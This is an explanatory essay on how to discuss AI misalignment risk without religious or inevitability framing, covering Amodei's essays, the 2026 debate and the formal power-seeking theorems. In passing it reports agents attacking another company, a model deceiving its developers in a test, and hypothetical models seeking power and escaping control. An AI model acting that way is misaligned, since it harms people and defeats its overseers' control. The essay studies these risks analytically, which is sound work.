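# How to communicate AI risk without religious or inevitability framings

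## What the advice is and how it arose

Since about 2023, critics have told many people who warn the public about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that they sound like prophets of the end times or treat disaster as already settled. A body of advice has developed in response. Its supporters ask speakers to drop the religious tone, admit what nobody knows, and stop calling outcomes "inevitable" when people could still prevent them. Opponents think this advice downplays or conceals the danger.

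### Basic terms and three claims of inevitability

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or shows behaviour that its developers did not intend and would not endorse. It can be minor, as when a chatbot flatters its users, or serious. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some people fear that misalignment poses such a risk because a very capable misaligned system could take control away from people. One long-standing reason for this fear is instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources, power and continued operation. People often summarise the worry as p(doom), their probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and they often give it without conditions or a date.

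Framing is selecting and wording parts of an issue so that a particular cause, judgement or remedy stands out. For example, one speaker may frame a laboratory accident as a security failure and another as the first sign of an AI takeover. Efficacy is an audience's belief that a proposed action would work and that they or their institutions can carry it out. Eschatology is teaching about the end of the world, judgement and salvation. "Doomerism" is a mostly pejorative word for the belief that AI will destroy humanity.

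"Inevitable" causes more trouble than any of these, because speakers attach it to three different claims:

- Inevitability of the technology: someone will build very powerful AI whatever anyone decides.
- Inevitability of misalignment: sufficiently capable AI is bound to become misaligned if developers train it by known methods.
- Inevitability of catastrophe: disaster will happen whatever anyone does.

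Suppose that three officials advise a minister. Ana is sure that some company or state will build very powerful AI, treaty or no treaty, but she thinks that careful training can make it safe. Ben is sure that today's training methods would produce a misaligned system, but he thinks that governments can agree not to build one. Neither of them has any reason to call disaster certain. Chloe agrees with Ana about the technology and with Ben about misalignment, and even she may expect monitoring and containment to stop a misaligned system before it does great harm. She would have to add that no defence works before she could call the catastrophe inevitable. (An official could be certain of disaster without sharing Ben's view, say because she expected terrorists to make a pathogen with a perfectly obedient AI. That would be a prediction about misuse.)

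Real speakers divide in much the same way. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the creation of the technology was "probably inevitable" from the moment people invented the transistor. Yet he denies that theory alone shows misalignment to be inevitable, or even probable, and he calls the belief that doom is inevitable false. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the rival company OpenAI, warned in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control. They speak of building the technology as a choice, and would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than give up that control. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, goes further and holds that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable,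 since regulation changes what is profitable for companies.

### Amodei's three rules

*The Adolescence of Technology* contains the fullest statement of the advice. Amodei published it on 26 January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which had an advance copy of the 38-page essay, reported that he meant to jar people and provoke a public debate. Most of the essay concerns five kinds of danger: AI systems that act against people of their own accord, misuse by those who want to destroy, misuse by those who want to seize power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very fast change. Misalignment falls mainly under the first, so he uses "AI risk" to mean much more than misalignment. Before turning to these dangers, he gives three rules for discussing them.

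He calls the first "Avoid doomerism", using the word more broadly than usual to cover both the belief that doom is inevitable and any habit of thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". He says the belief is false and self-fulfilling. He does not explain how it would fulfil itself, but presumably people who think nothing can help will not try the things that might. His objection to the habit rests on his impression of recent history. When worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, he writes, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, often through sensationalist social media accounts. They used language that reminded listeners of religion or science fiction, and they demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. A backlash followed, and the issue became culturally polarized and politically gridlocked. Whether the rhetoric caused the backlash is an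 empirical question. By 2026 political fashion had swung the other way while, in his view, real danger had come considerably closer. He therefore wants a sober, factual way of speaking about risk that can outlast such swings, and he claims that Anthropic spoke this way both when talk of risk was popular and when it was not.

The second rule is "Acknowledge uncertainty". Amodei says his concerns could turn out to be moot. AI may advance far more slowly than he imagines, or it may advance quickly and some or all of the dangers may not appear, or dangers he has not considered may appear instead. He does not mean to convey certainty "or even likelihood", though he reports growing confidence in the progress of AI and sees a "very strong chance" of powerful AI within the next few years. He does not think uncertainty justifies waiting, because people have to plan anyway. But because of it, people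 looking for evidence of danger must search in a way that could also turn up evidence that the danger is absent.

The third rule, "Intervene as surgically as possible", concerns what people ask for rather than how they describe the danger. He supports voluntary measures by companies without reservation and thinks that some government action will be necessary too. But governments can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks, and he grants some chance that the doubters are right. Regulations also often backfire, especially when a technology is changing quickly. Later in the essay he draws on Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, rules the company imposed on itself, where lines that had seemed important in advance looked silly in retrospect. So he asks for rules that are simple, avoid collateral damage and impose no more burden than necessary, with export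 controls on advanced chips as his model. He thinks the attitude that no action is too extreme when humanity is at stake leads in practice to backlash. He leaves room for much stronger measures later, if stronger evidence of imminent and concrete danger emerges and people understand the danger well enough to write rules against it.

He also advises speakers to be precise about which AI they mean. He means "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work by itself on tasks that take days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. This lets him describe the harms he worries about without claiming that today's chatbots could cause them.

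This advice leaves room for strong warnings. Amodei wrote that he wanted "to jolt people awake". He thought it absurd to shrug off the dangers, and complained that many American policymakers were doing so. But he also wrote that humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively and carefully. Similarly, he rejected the argument that training inevitably teaches AI systems to seek power, but accepted that they might well come to behave destructively for other reasons.

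### The footnote on prophecy and its source

In a footnote to the phrase about quasi-religious thinking, Amodei describes his rule as symmetric to a point he had made earlier about the benefits of AI, and concludes that prophecies of salvation and prophecies of doom are unhelpful "for basically the same reasons". He does not list the reasons. The most likely place to find them is the earlier essay he refers to, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024).

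That essay describes at length what AI might do for medicine, mental health, poverty, peace and work if everything went well. Amodei opened it with four reasons why he and Anthropic had previously said so little about such benefits. One was that market forces drive the basic technology and many of its benefits, so these seem inevitable unless the risks derail everything. The risks, he argued, "are not predetermined", and people can greatly change their likelihood. By this reasoning, a speaker with limited time does more good by talking about the risks.

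The other three reasons are cautions about tone:

- Propaganda. When AI companies praise the benefits of AI they can sound like propagandists, or like people who want to distract from the harms. Amodei also thought it bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", that is, promoting something in which one has a financial stake.
- Grandiosity. Many public figures in AI risk, and company leaders too, put him off by talking about the world after artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) as if they had a personal mission to bring it about, like a prophet who leads his people to salvation. He thought it dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own, and dangerous to see practical technological goals in religious terms.
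- "Sci-fi" baggage. Talk of uploaded minds, space exploration and cyberpunk cities makes listeners take the claims less seriously. Amodei's complaint here was not that such technologies are impossible. The tone brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable, he argued, and the result often reads like a fantasy for a small subculture.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei extended two of his 2024 cautions, against religious language and science-fiction language, from descriptions of a wonderful future to descriptions of a terrible one. If the reasons are the same, they are presumably that prophecy of either kind makes the subject feel unreal, carries assumptions that nobody has argued for, and draws attention away from practical work. Amodei had also worried in 2024 about companies sounding like propagandists when they advertise AI's benefits, but it was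 a number of critics who made the parallel complaint during 2026 about companies that advertise its dangers.

### The debate from 2023 to the end of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter whose signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a single-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei, who both headed leading AI companies, signed it but did not stop building AI systems. Amodei later wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

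Official attitudes to AI changed in 2025. That February the American vice-president, JD Vance, told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. When Amodei wrote his three rules the following winter, he thought the governments he was addressing let opportunity drive many of their decisions, although the public was still worried. He had asked for sobriety, but not every reviewer found it in his essay. The day after it was published, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, described it as both a marketing message and an "impassioned prophecy", though he accepted that Amodei was sincere.

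Events in the summer of 2026 brought back the language of danger. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the company Hugging Face. Late that month, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government for tools to slow AI down if that became necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Pacing here means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Some people at Anthropic were also less measured than Amodei, its chief. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the company with a public warning about human extinction. The same month Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work there, said, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" (The Straits Times, November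 2026, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*).

In January Amodei had described a substantial slowdown as untenable, but on 12 September he called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He cited the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing part in building its own successors. He said Anthropic's warnings had already brought accusations of hype and of "doomerism", which he had told others to avoid. Karpf noted that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, but asked why anyone should trust the company then winning the race to set its pace.

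Other critics objected to the story told about AI rather than to the plan. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) objected to a choice between apocalypse and redemption that leaves out data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called the destruction of humanity by AI a story that the industry has imposed, and wanted people to challenge it. *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems*, in Arc Digital, repeated the charge of religion, describing "certainty and devotion resembling religion" in the small group that it said dominates the industry's idea of safety. It granted that existential risk deserves some attention but objected that a fixation on apocalypse ignores the problems of AI already in use. *Amodeis ”sekt*, from the Swedish news service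 Omni, relayed a Washington Post investigation that portrayed Anthropic's culture as almost cult-like.

By November the executives were arguing mainly about control. Altman said early in the month that a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if people had to give up all agency in exchange. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer at Meta, announced that superintelligence was arriving. But in the same post, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026), he urged the industry to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable, and said that a good outcome probably required companies to leave their "default path". On 26 November, a week after Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei had to deny that he wanted humanity to surrender its free will to AI. The Straits Times reported that denial alongside his prediction, in late 2024, that AI systems would be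 leaders who order people around.

The most recent exchange began on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) restated his objection to fatalism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, though people sometimes imagine that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. On that basis he proposed legislation, including a speed limit on the use of AI to build its successors, but he still rejected a complete stop. Altman and Brockman published their own essay on limits to superintelligence a few hours later. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026) linked the new prospects for such laws to sweeping Democratic victories in the midterm elections and to growing public concern.

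Some of those who fear AI most found this too mild. Representative Greg Casar responded that the country must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and pointed to a bill he and Senator Bernie Sanders had already written (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complained that Amodei opens hopefully by asserting, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz agreed that careless builders could make the risks much worse, but he considered even Anthropic's standard of care "woefully inadequate".

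## Judging the charge that AI warnings are religious

Amodei asks people not to think about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way", but gives no test for when someone is doing so. Scholars of religion have come closer to one. They studied enthusiasts' promises about AI before they studied the warnings, so several of the features they look for fit promises better than warnings.

### What scholars of religion noticed

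The idea got its standard form from Robert Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), which compared popular science books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. Geraci found three elements in both: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new world to replace it, and the expectation of purified bodies to live in there. In the popular science books, writers such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil looked forward to moving human minds into machines. They had no God to guarantee the new world, so they relied on evolution. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Apocalypse?*, the language reminded Geraci of Christianity with God taken out and "your pick of cosmic science laws" put in. He first noticed it in the early 2000s and is now surprised to find it nearly everywhere.

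The anthropologist Beth Singler studied fear as well as hope. She attended a two-day conference of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and death, and read LessWrong, an online forum on rational thinking that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. At the conference, one speaker called for an end to suffering, and participants discussed Earth as if it were disposable. When Singler suggested that the group's search for the ultimate ground of "the good" sounded like talk about God, its members firmly denied it.

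Singler studied a 2010 scare on LessWrong. A user, Roko, imagined a future superintelligence that would punish anyone who had known it might exist but had not helped to build it. Yudkowsky banned the topic and wrote that the post had caused some readers "actual psychological damage", while other members recognised in it the hell they had learned about in Sunday school. Singler found anxiety beneath one group's hope and the other's despair, and she thought both groups acted like prophets by criticising the present and telling people how to act. Roko's idea is not typical of AI warnings, though, because people who warn the public about misalignment do not usually claim that a machine will judge people for their loyalty.

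Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, make an accusation that is as much about politics as religion. Their acronym TESCREAL covers seven overlapping movements:

- transhumanism;
- extropianism, an early and very optimistic form of it;
- singularitarianism, which expects AI to improve itself at runaway speed;
- cosmism, which wants intelligence to spread through space;
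- rationalism, in the sense of the LessWrong community;
- effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good;
- longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live in the far future.

Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They also argue that people in the movement use words such as "safety" to evade accountability. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents paradise as the motive in *The TESCREAL Bundle* and mocks the chief executives who promise that AGI will bring utopia "any day now". Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which people can write safety protocols. Globaia, which has made a simplified guide to the seven movements in the bundle, cautions that not everyone associated with them holds all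 the views, and that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these movements.

In 2026 the subject reached general magazines. In TIME's *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, Liz Bucar, a scholar of religion, used the word "eschatology" more broadly, for anyone's beliefs, religious or not, about where things are heading and what that implies for the present. Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist, thinks people can build a better future with free childcare and buses, while Stephen Miller, an architect of the American immigration crackdown, thinks the country was better in the past and can be again through deportations. Bucar objects that technology leaders' eschatology shapes how companies develop AI behind closed doors. She cannot object merely to their having one, since by her definition everyone does, including a person who expects AI to turn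 out dull and harmless. Her charge is milder than the one Geraci's readers sometimes draw from his work.

### The stages of an apocalypse, tried on a warning and a promise

In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) divides the pattern into six stages and finds all six in talk about AI. But Thelot combines statements from many speakers, which makes the match look closer than it is. A fairer test compares the stages with one warning and one promise.

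The warning comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with him. Soares gave the main argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that if AI systems do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people "tend to die as a side effect". The promise is Elon Musk's prediction that "Money won’t matter in 2036". In *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, the essayist Sam Kahn (a different Kahn from the one who reviewed Amodei's essay) compares this prediction to a preacher telling people that the millennium is coming, so they should give their money now.

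| Stage | Yudkowsky and Soares's warning | Musk's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state: people find the present world bad | Poor fit. The present world is what they want to save | Weak fit. People will leave the need for money behind |
| Prophecy: someone foretells an event and calls on people to prepare | Good fit | Half fits. Musk foretells an event, but his listeners can relax |
| Tribulation: a time of trials, which usually only the worthy survive | No fit. Everyone dies, worthy or not | Absent |
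| Existential risk: humanity's survival is at stake | Good fit | Absent |
| Intervention: a god, or some human breakthrough, saves the world | Loose fit. Governments step in | Good fit. AI does the saving |
| Utopia: a perfect age follows | Absent | Good fit |

Warnings of human extinction from AI only partly resemble religious prophecies of apocalypse. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian Thomas Moynihan argues that an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, while extinction ends morality and leaves nobody to care.

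Some of the matches are also too easy. Every warning contains a prediction and a call to act, and Thelot's idea of intervention covers both scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second and a change in how governments regulate a technology. Yudkowsky and Soares do hope for something of the kind. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that officials who share their concern cannot solve the problem unless far more officials, in America and abroad, get involved. But by that standard, a kitchen fire also involves prophecy, mortal danger and intervention. An apocalypse differs from an ordinary emergency because it includes a soiled world, the sorting of the worthy from the unworthy, and a paradise at the end.

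Thelot's full sequence fits a speaker who both warns and promises, saying that AI may kill everyone or may end disease and poverty, depending on whether the right people build it. Thelot casts the technologist who finds out how to prevent misalignment as the saviour in this story. The journalist Sigal Samuel reduced the story to a wager, which Christianity Today reprinted: life as we know it may be over soon, something might save us, and the stakes are so high that we should bet everything on it. An AI company that publishes both warnings and promises is more vulnerable to the religious charge than Yudkowsky is.

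### Four claims inside the charge

People who call AI warnings religious tend to conflate four claims, each of which needs its own proof: that the story is structured like a religious one, that the idea developed from religious ideas, that the community behaves like a sect, and that its members believe without evidence.

The easiest claim to support is that a warning has the same shape as a religious story. A critic compares the warning with the religious pattern, then does the same with a few warnings that nobody considers religious, though critics tend to skip this second step. The resemblance doesn't show whether the warning is true. A flood forecast can closely resemble the story of Noah and still be correct.

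Ancestry is harder to establish, because a historian has to trace who borrowed from whom, and people can arrive at the same idea separately. Geraci traces technology's promise of salvation to Christian theology in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*. Moynihan finds theological precedents for the fears as well. Late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham imagined a God of unlimited power whom no human idea of goodness could bind, and they distinguished the way God had chosen to act from everything God could have done. Moynihan compares this distinction to the one between aligned and unaligned superintelligence. He also cites the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who believed that intelligence would outgrow humanity and that its triumph would require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind".

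These parallels with religion are mostly resemblances rather than evidence of descent, though European thinkers probably inherited something from a thousand years of Christianity. Gebru and Torres also make a claim about descent, but they trace the ideas behind AGI to eugenics rather than theology. If they are right, the public has good reason to ask whose welfare the builders of AGI have in mind. But the history of eugenics has no bearing on whether a misaligned system could escape control, which the public would still need to know.

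Whether a community behaves like a sect is a question for fieldwork. An observer would want to know how members treat dissenters, whether a leader's word settles arguments, what it costs to leave, and what happens when a prediction fails. The evidence is mixed:

- Yudkowsky's ban on discussing Roko's idea looks bad. Effective altruists can pledge at least a tenth of their income for life, which Singler compared to a tithe. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, recalls months among such people a decade ago, and his impression that their rationalism, at its extremes, amounted to "a kind of madness".
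- On the other side, LessWrong's members criticise one another's posts at great length. An insider wrote in The Free Press' *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* that AI researchers joke about "building God" and that nobody means it literally. The same writer describes AI workers as less religious than other Americans. (Insiders are not neutral witnesses, and a sect need not believe in God.)

If the sect claim is true, members' opinions deserve less weight, but their arguments are no better or worse. A thousand people who learned a view from the same few teachers, and who would lose friends by giving it up, do not hold a thousand independent opinions.

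That leaves belief without evidence, the only claim of the four that bears directly on whether anyone should accept the warning. To prove it, a critic must go through the reasons that believers actually give and show that they would give the same ones if there were no danger. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, did some of this work for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Its reviewer called the central thesis unproven, because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. This is serious criticism, but it is criticism of an incomplete case and too much confidence. Faith is another matter. (Some critics go further and say that no observation could count against theories of misalignment, which is a question about the theories themselves.)

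Most of the trouble comes from showing that AI warnings resemble religious ones, which is easy, and then concluding that they can be discounted, which is harder to justify. Thelot lays out the parallels and infers from them, without examining how AI systems behave, that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

### The genetic fallacy and a better argument

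Thelot's inference is close to the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief by its origin instead of the reasons for it. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a "primeval atom", and some physicists distrusted the idea because it sounded like Genesis. It did resemble Genesis, but in the 1960s astronomers detected the faint radiation that a hot beginning should have left behind, which supported the idea regardless of the resemblance.

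Moynihan describes a similar dispute among historians of ideas. In 1949 the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress was illegitimate because it was Christian eschatology in disguise. Moynihan calls this kind of attack "genealogical undermining". Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people came to believe in progress because the apocalypse kept failing to arrive, which let them see history as something they made themselves. But he also thought Christianity had taught them to expect complete answers, so they stretched the sensible idea of progress until it seemed to supply one. Moynihan suspects that something like this is now happening to the idea of existential risk. On Blumenberg's account, then, a reader can use an idea's religious ancestry to decide where to look for exaggeration. Moynihan finds exaggeration in the hope that an aligned AI would settle every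 question for good, though he still calls the risks "very real".

There is a better argument in the neighbourhood of the fallacy. Suppose people tell stories of doom and deliverance whatever the facts, simply because such stories are gripping. Then the appearance of another one is weak evidence that doom is near, just as a dog that barks at everybody is poor evidence of a burglar. Probability theory gives the size of the discount:

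odds after hearing the warning = odds before × (chance of such a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of such a warning if it is not)

Suppose a listener thinks the danger is 2 per cent likely, then hears a warning. If such warnings are ten times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, the listener's estimate should rise to about 17 per cent. If people would give the warning 90 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 80 per cent of the time when it is not, the estimate should rise only to about 2.2 per cent. It still does not fall below 2 per cent, so a warning that deserves a heavy discount is not evidence of safety.

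Believers should apply the discount to themselves, because the pull of a familiar story can feel from the inside like the force of an argument. Moynihan makes a related point about motifs that people repeated for centuries before anyone examined them: if they still appeal, the reasons may not be rational ones. Many people have also learned from experience that a clever argument can sound convincing and be wrong, and they are right to hesitate over a long chain of reasoning about superintelligence. If they let this settle everything, though, they could never accept a surprising truth. What escapes the discount is evidence that would look different in a safe world. A test in which a model deceives its developers, or the attack on Hugging Face, does not turn up whatever the facts. (Neither is evidence of extinction by itself.)

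A harsher critic would point to past predictions of doom that failed. Thelot cites a list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, mentions Malthus's population catastrophe and the Y2K computer bug, and recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". These failures should count against people who confidently predict doom, and against Yudkowsky in particular. But the record is a little unfair. It could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it, and Y2K is a doubtful failure because programmers spent years repairing the software. Shariatmadari concludes that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right, and that readers have every incentive to disbelieve them.

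Climate scientists have shown that a record of past predictions can earn trust for a frightening forecast. Of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all projected warming and ten came close to the rate that followed. People who forecast an AI catastrophe have no such record. Forecasters of AI capabilities have had some successes and have at times underestimated progress, but predicting what AI can do is different from predicting how it will affect people.

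### Plagues, conquests and the promoters of AI

When a sceptic in an online debate about the "AI messiah" compared AI warnings to messianic prophecy, defenders offered other comparisons. They imagined a physicist in 1942 warning that atomic weapons were coming, perhaps in ten years and perhaps in a hundred, and that humanity might go extinct if it did not prepare, and a doctor in January 2020 who wanted to lock down a whole province over an unfamiliar disease. They also cited the Aztecs, who heard in 1519 that strangers had arrived in giant boats and soon lost their empire to them. (The story that priests took the strangers for a returning god is probably a later invention, but the comparison does not depend on it.) The defenders liked the conquest best as a model for AI because a small group with better technology overcame a much larger society.

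The sceptic answered that these cases belonged to a different class. The claim at issue was that a godlike creature is coming, and that people will have heaven on earth if they do the right things before it arrives and perish if they don't. The sceptic said claims like this are rarely correct. One defender partly agreed, saying that disasters are easy to find in the historical record but that an arrival that brought heaven on earth is very hard to find.

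Each side could keep choosing comparisons indefinitely. The defenders picked warnings that came true and left out others, such as the American swine flu alarm of 1976, when the government vaccinated some 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. Still, a few true cases are enough to show that an alarming story can be correct. Unlike the preachers, the defenders' physicist could also point to a chain reaction that other physicists could check.

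The debate also raised a more useful suspicion, that some warnings may be better known than the evidence warrants because they make better stories. A story with one powerful villain and a sudden climax is easy to retell. A gradual loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another to many different systems, is harder to dramatise because it has no villain. A speaker who leads with the sudden version should be able to give a reason other than its drama.

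The charge also fits many of the people who promote AI, as Geraci's original examples did. Some of them invite it:

- Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, registered a church for the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, reports that he closed it in 2021 and announced its return in 2023.
- Will Manidis, a Christian entrepreneur, told Mother Jones' *Tech billionaires want Christians to believe in AI* (2026) that the technology world had failed to communicate "a coherent apologetic", the theologian's word for a defence of the faith to outsiders.
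- La Nación's *Por qué los oligarcas tecnológicos están dispuestos a arriesgar el apocalipsis* reports that Jeremy Nixon, founder of an AI centre, compared the technology to the Second Coming. The investor Peter Thiel has described the Antichrist as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, which leaves the warners on the wrong side.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has made the charge against his own industry. According to Christianity Today, he suspects that much of the enthusiasm for AGI comes from "misplaced religious impulses".

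This reply does not clear the people who warn, since both sides could be preaching. But it does prevent one misuse of the charge. Nobody can dismiss the warnings for their religious form and then go on building AI on the strength of promises that have more of it. (Whether talk of doom also makes money for the industry is a separate matter.)

### Checking a draft for religious form

A speaker can make a sound argument in the form of a sermon, and can present a bad one very soberly. The reason to check is that religious form gives listeners an excuse to stop before they reach the evidence. It goes deeper than single words such as "godlike", which are easy to replace. A draft should pass five checks:

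1. It names a mechanism. Soares does this when he says that AI systems would use up resources that people need. "A reckoning is coming" gives listeners nothing to examine.
2. It says which observations would change the speaker's mind. The open questions in the Lawfare review are a good place to look for them. For instance, a speaker might worry less if independent testers found fewer unintended aims in each more capable model, in tests that the models could not recognise as tests.
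3. It contains a dated claim that can fail. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said that those who build AI sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade is out, and he put the chance at about 10 per cent. That has a date, but if everyone is alive in 2030 he can fairly reply that he thought it nine times as likely as not. A speaker needs some nearer and humbler prediction as well. Musk's promise about money, whatever its other faults, passes this check.
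4. It has no elect. No small group should appear as the only people able to understand the danger or lead others through it, and survival should not be a reward for having believed.
5. It promises no paradise. Moynihan suggests aiming for a world that is "survivable rather than solved".

The sentence "The reckoning is near, and only those who understand alignment can lead us through it to an age of plenty" fails every check. A replacement might read, "Companies are giving AI agents more freedom to act, and in July one company's agents attacked another firm. I expect at least one more attack like it by the end of next year. If agents are doing far more work by then and no such attack has happened, I will think the problem is easier than I do now." The speaker can then explain how bad such an attack might become, and why.

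## Arguing that misalignment is possible without calling it inevitable

Speakers who want to name a mechanism for misalignment usually start with instrumental convergence. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes a short version from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Even a robot with a mundane goal has a reason to stay switched on. People disagree about how often a trained system would act on such a reason, and how far it would go.

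### From many tasks to a habit of seeking power

Amodei set out the pessimists' argument before he attacked it, and his version is easy to follow:

1. A company trains a model to carry out many kinds of task on its own, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug.
2. A few strategies help with nearly all of these tasks. One is to gain as much power as the setting allows.
3. Training reinforces whatever works, so the model picks up the general lesson. It may acquire a plain tendency to seek power, or it may learn to reason about each new task in a way that predictably leads there.
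4. Once it is out in the world, the model treats the world as one more task and seeks power in it at people's expense.
5. A capable enough model takes control of the world's resources, and disempowers or destroys humanity as a side effect.

Companies train models on varied tasks. Whether power helps with nearly all of them is partly a mathematical question, and there are theorems about it. No theorem settles whether a model would learn that power is generally useful and then apply that lesson to the whole world, because that depends on how neural networks generalise.

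### A choice between one outcome and three

Suppose a robot stands at a junction. Turning left leads to being switched off for good, while turning right lets it choose freely among three other outcomes. Nobody knows what the robot wants, so we draw a reward for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution, and we assume the robot cares only about where it ends up.

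Ties have probability zero, so exactly one outcome is the best. Nothing distinguishes the four outcomes in advance, so each has a 1/4 chance of being the best one. Three lie to the right, so the probability that turning right is best is 3/4. With 99 outcomes on the right instead of three, it would be 99 per cent. The robot in this example avoids the off switch because most of the things it might want are elsewhere, not because it fears death or wants power.

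*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a more general result that doesn't assume independent draws. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward is on the right. Whenever turning left is best, swapping the reward on the left with one of those on the right makes turning right best. Each arrangement that favours the left is therefore paired with one that favours the right, so arrangements favouring the left can never outnumber those favouring the right. The same argument works wherever the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one.

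They also gave power a definition, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current situation, and V(s) is the most reward it could collect from there on. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can no longer change it. γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about the future, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The average is over all the reward functions the agent might have. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that is switched off for good has power 1/2, and one that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers has power 2/3.

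Turner and colleagues illustrated the result with the video game Pac-Man. One turn leads straight to a ghost, which ends the game, while the others leave thousands of possible futures open. For most ways of scoring the game, including ones unrelated to the real score, the best policy over the long run is to stay alive.

The theorem shows only a tendency across reward functions. It covers optimal policies in finite environments, though Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to generalise. It also requires an agent that looks ahead, since one that cares only about its next step gains nothing from keeping options open. Even for agents that look ahead, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small environment where the move that gains more power is the best one only a third of the time. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would gather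 resources to the detriment of everyone else, but they did not yet understand formally when power-seeking agents would disempower others.

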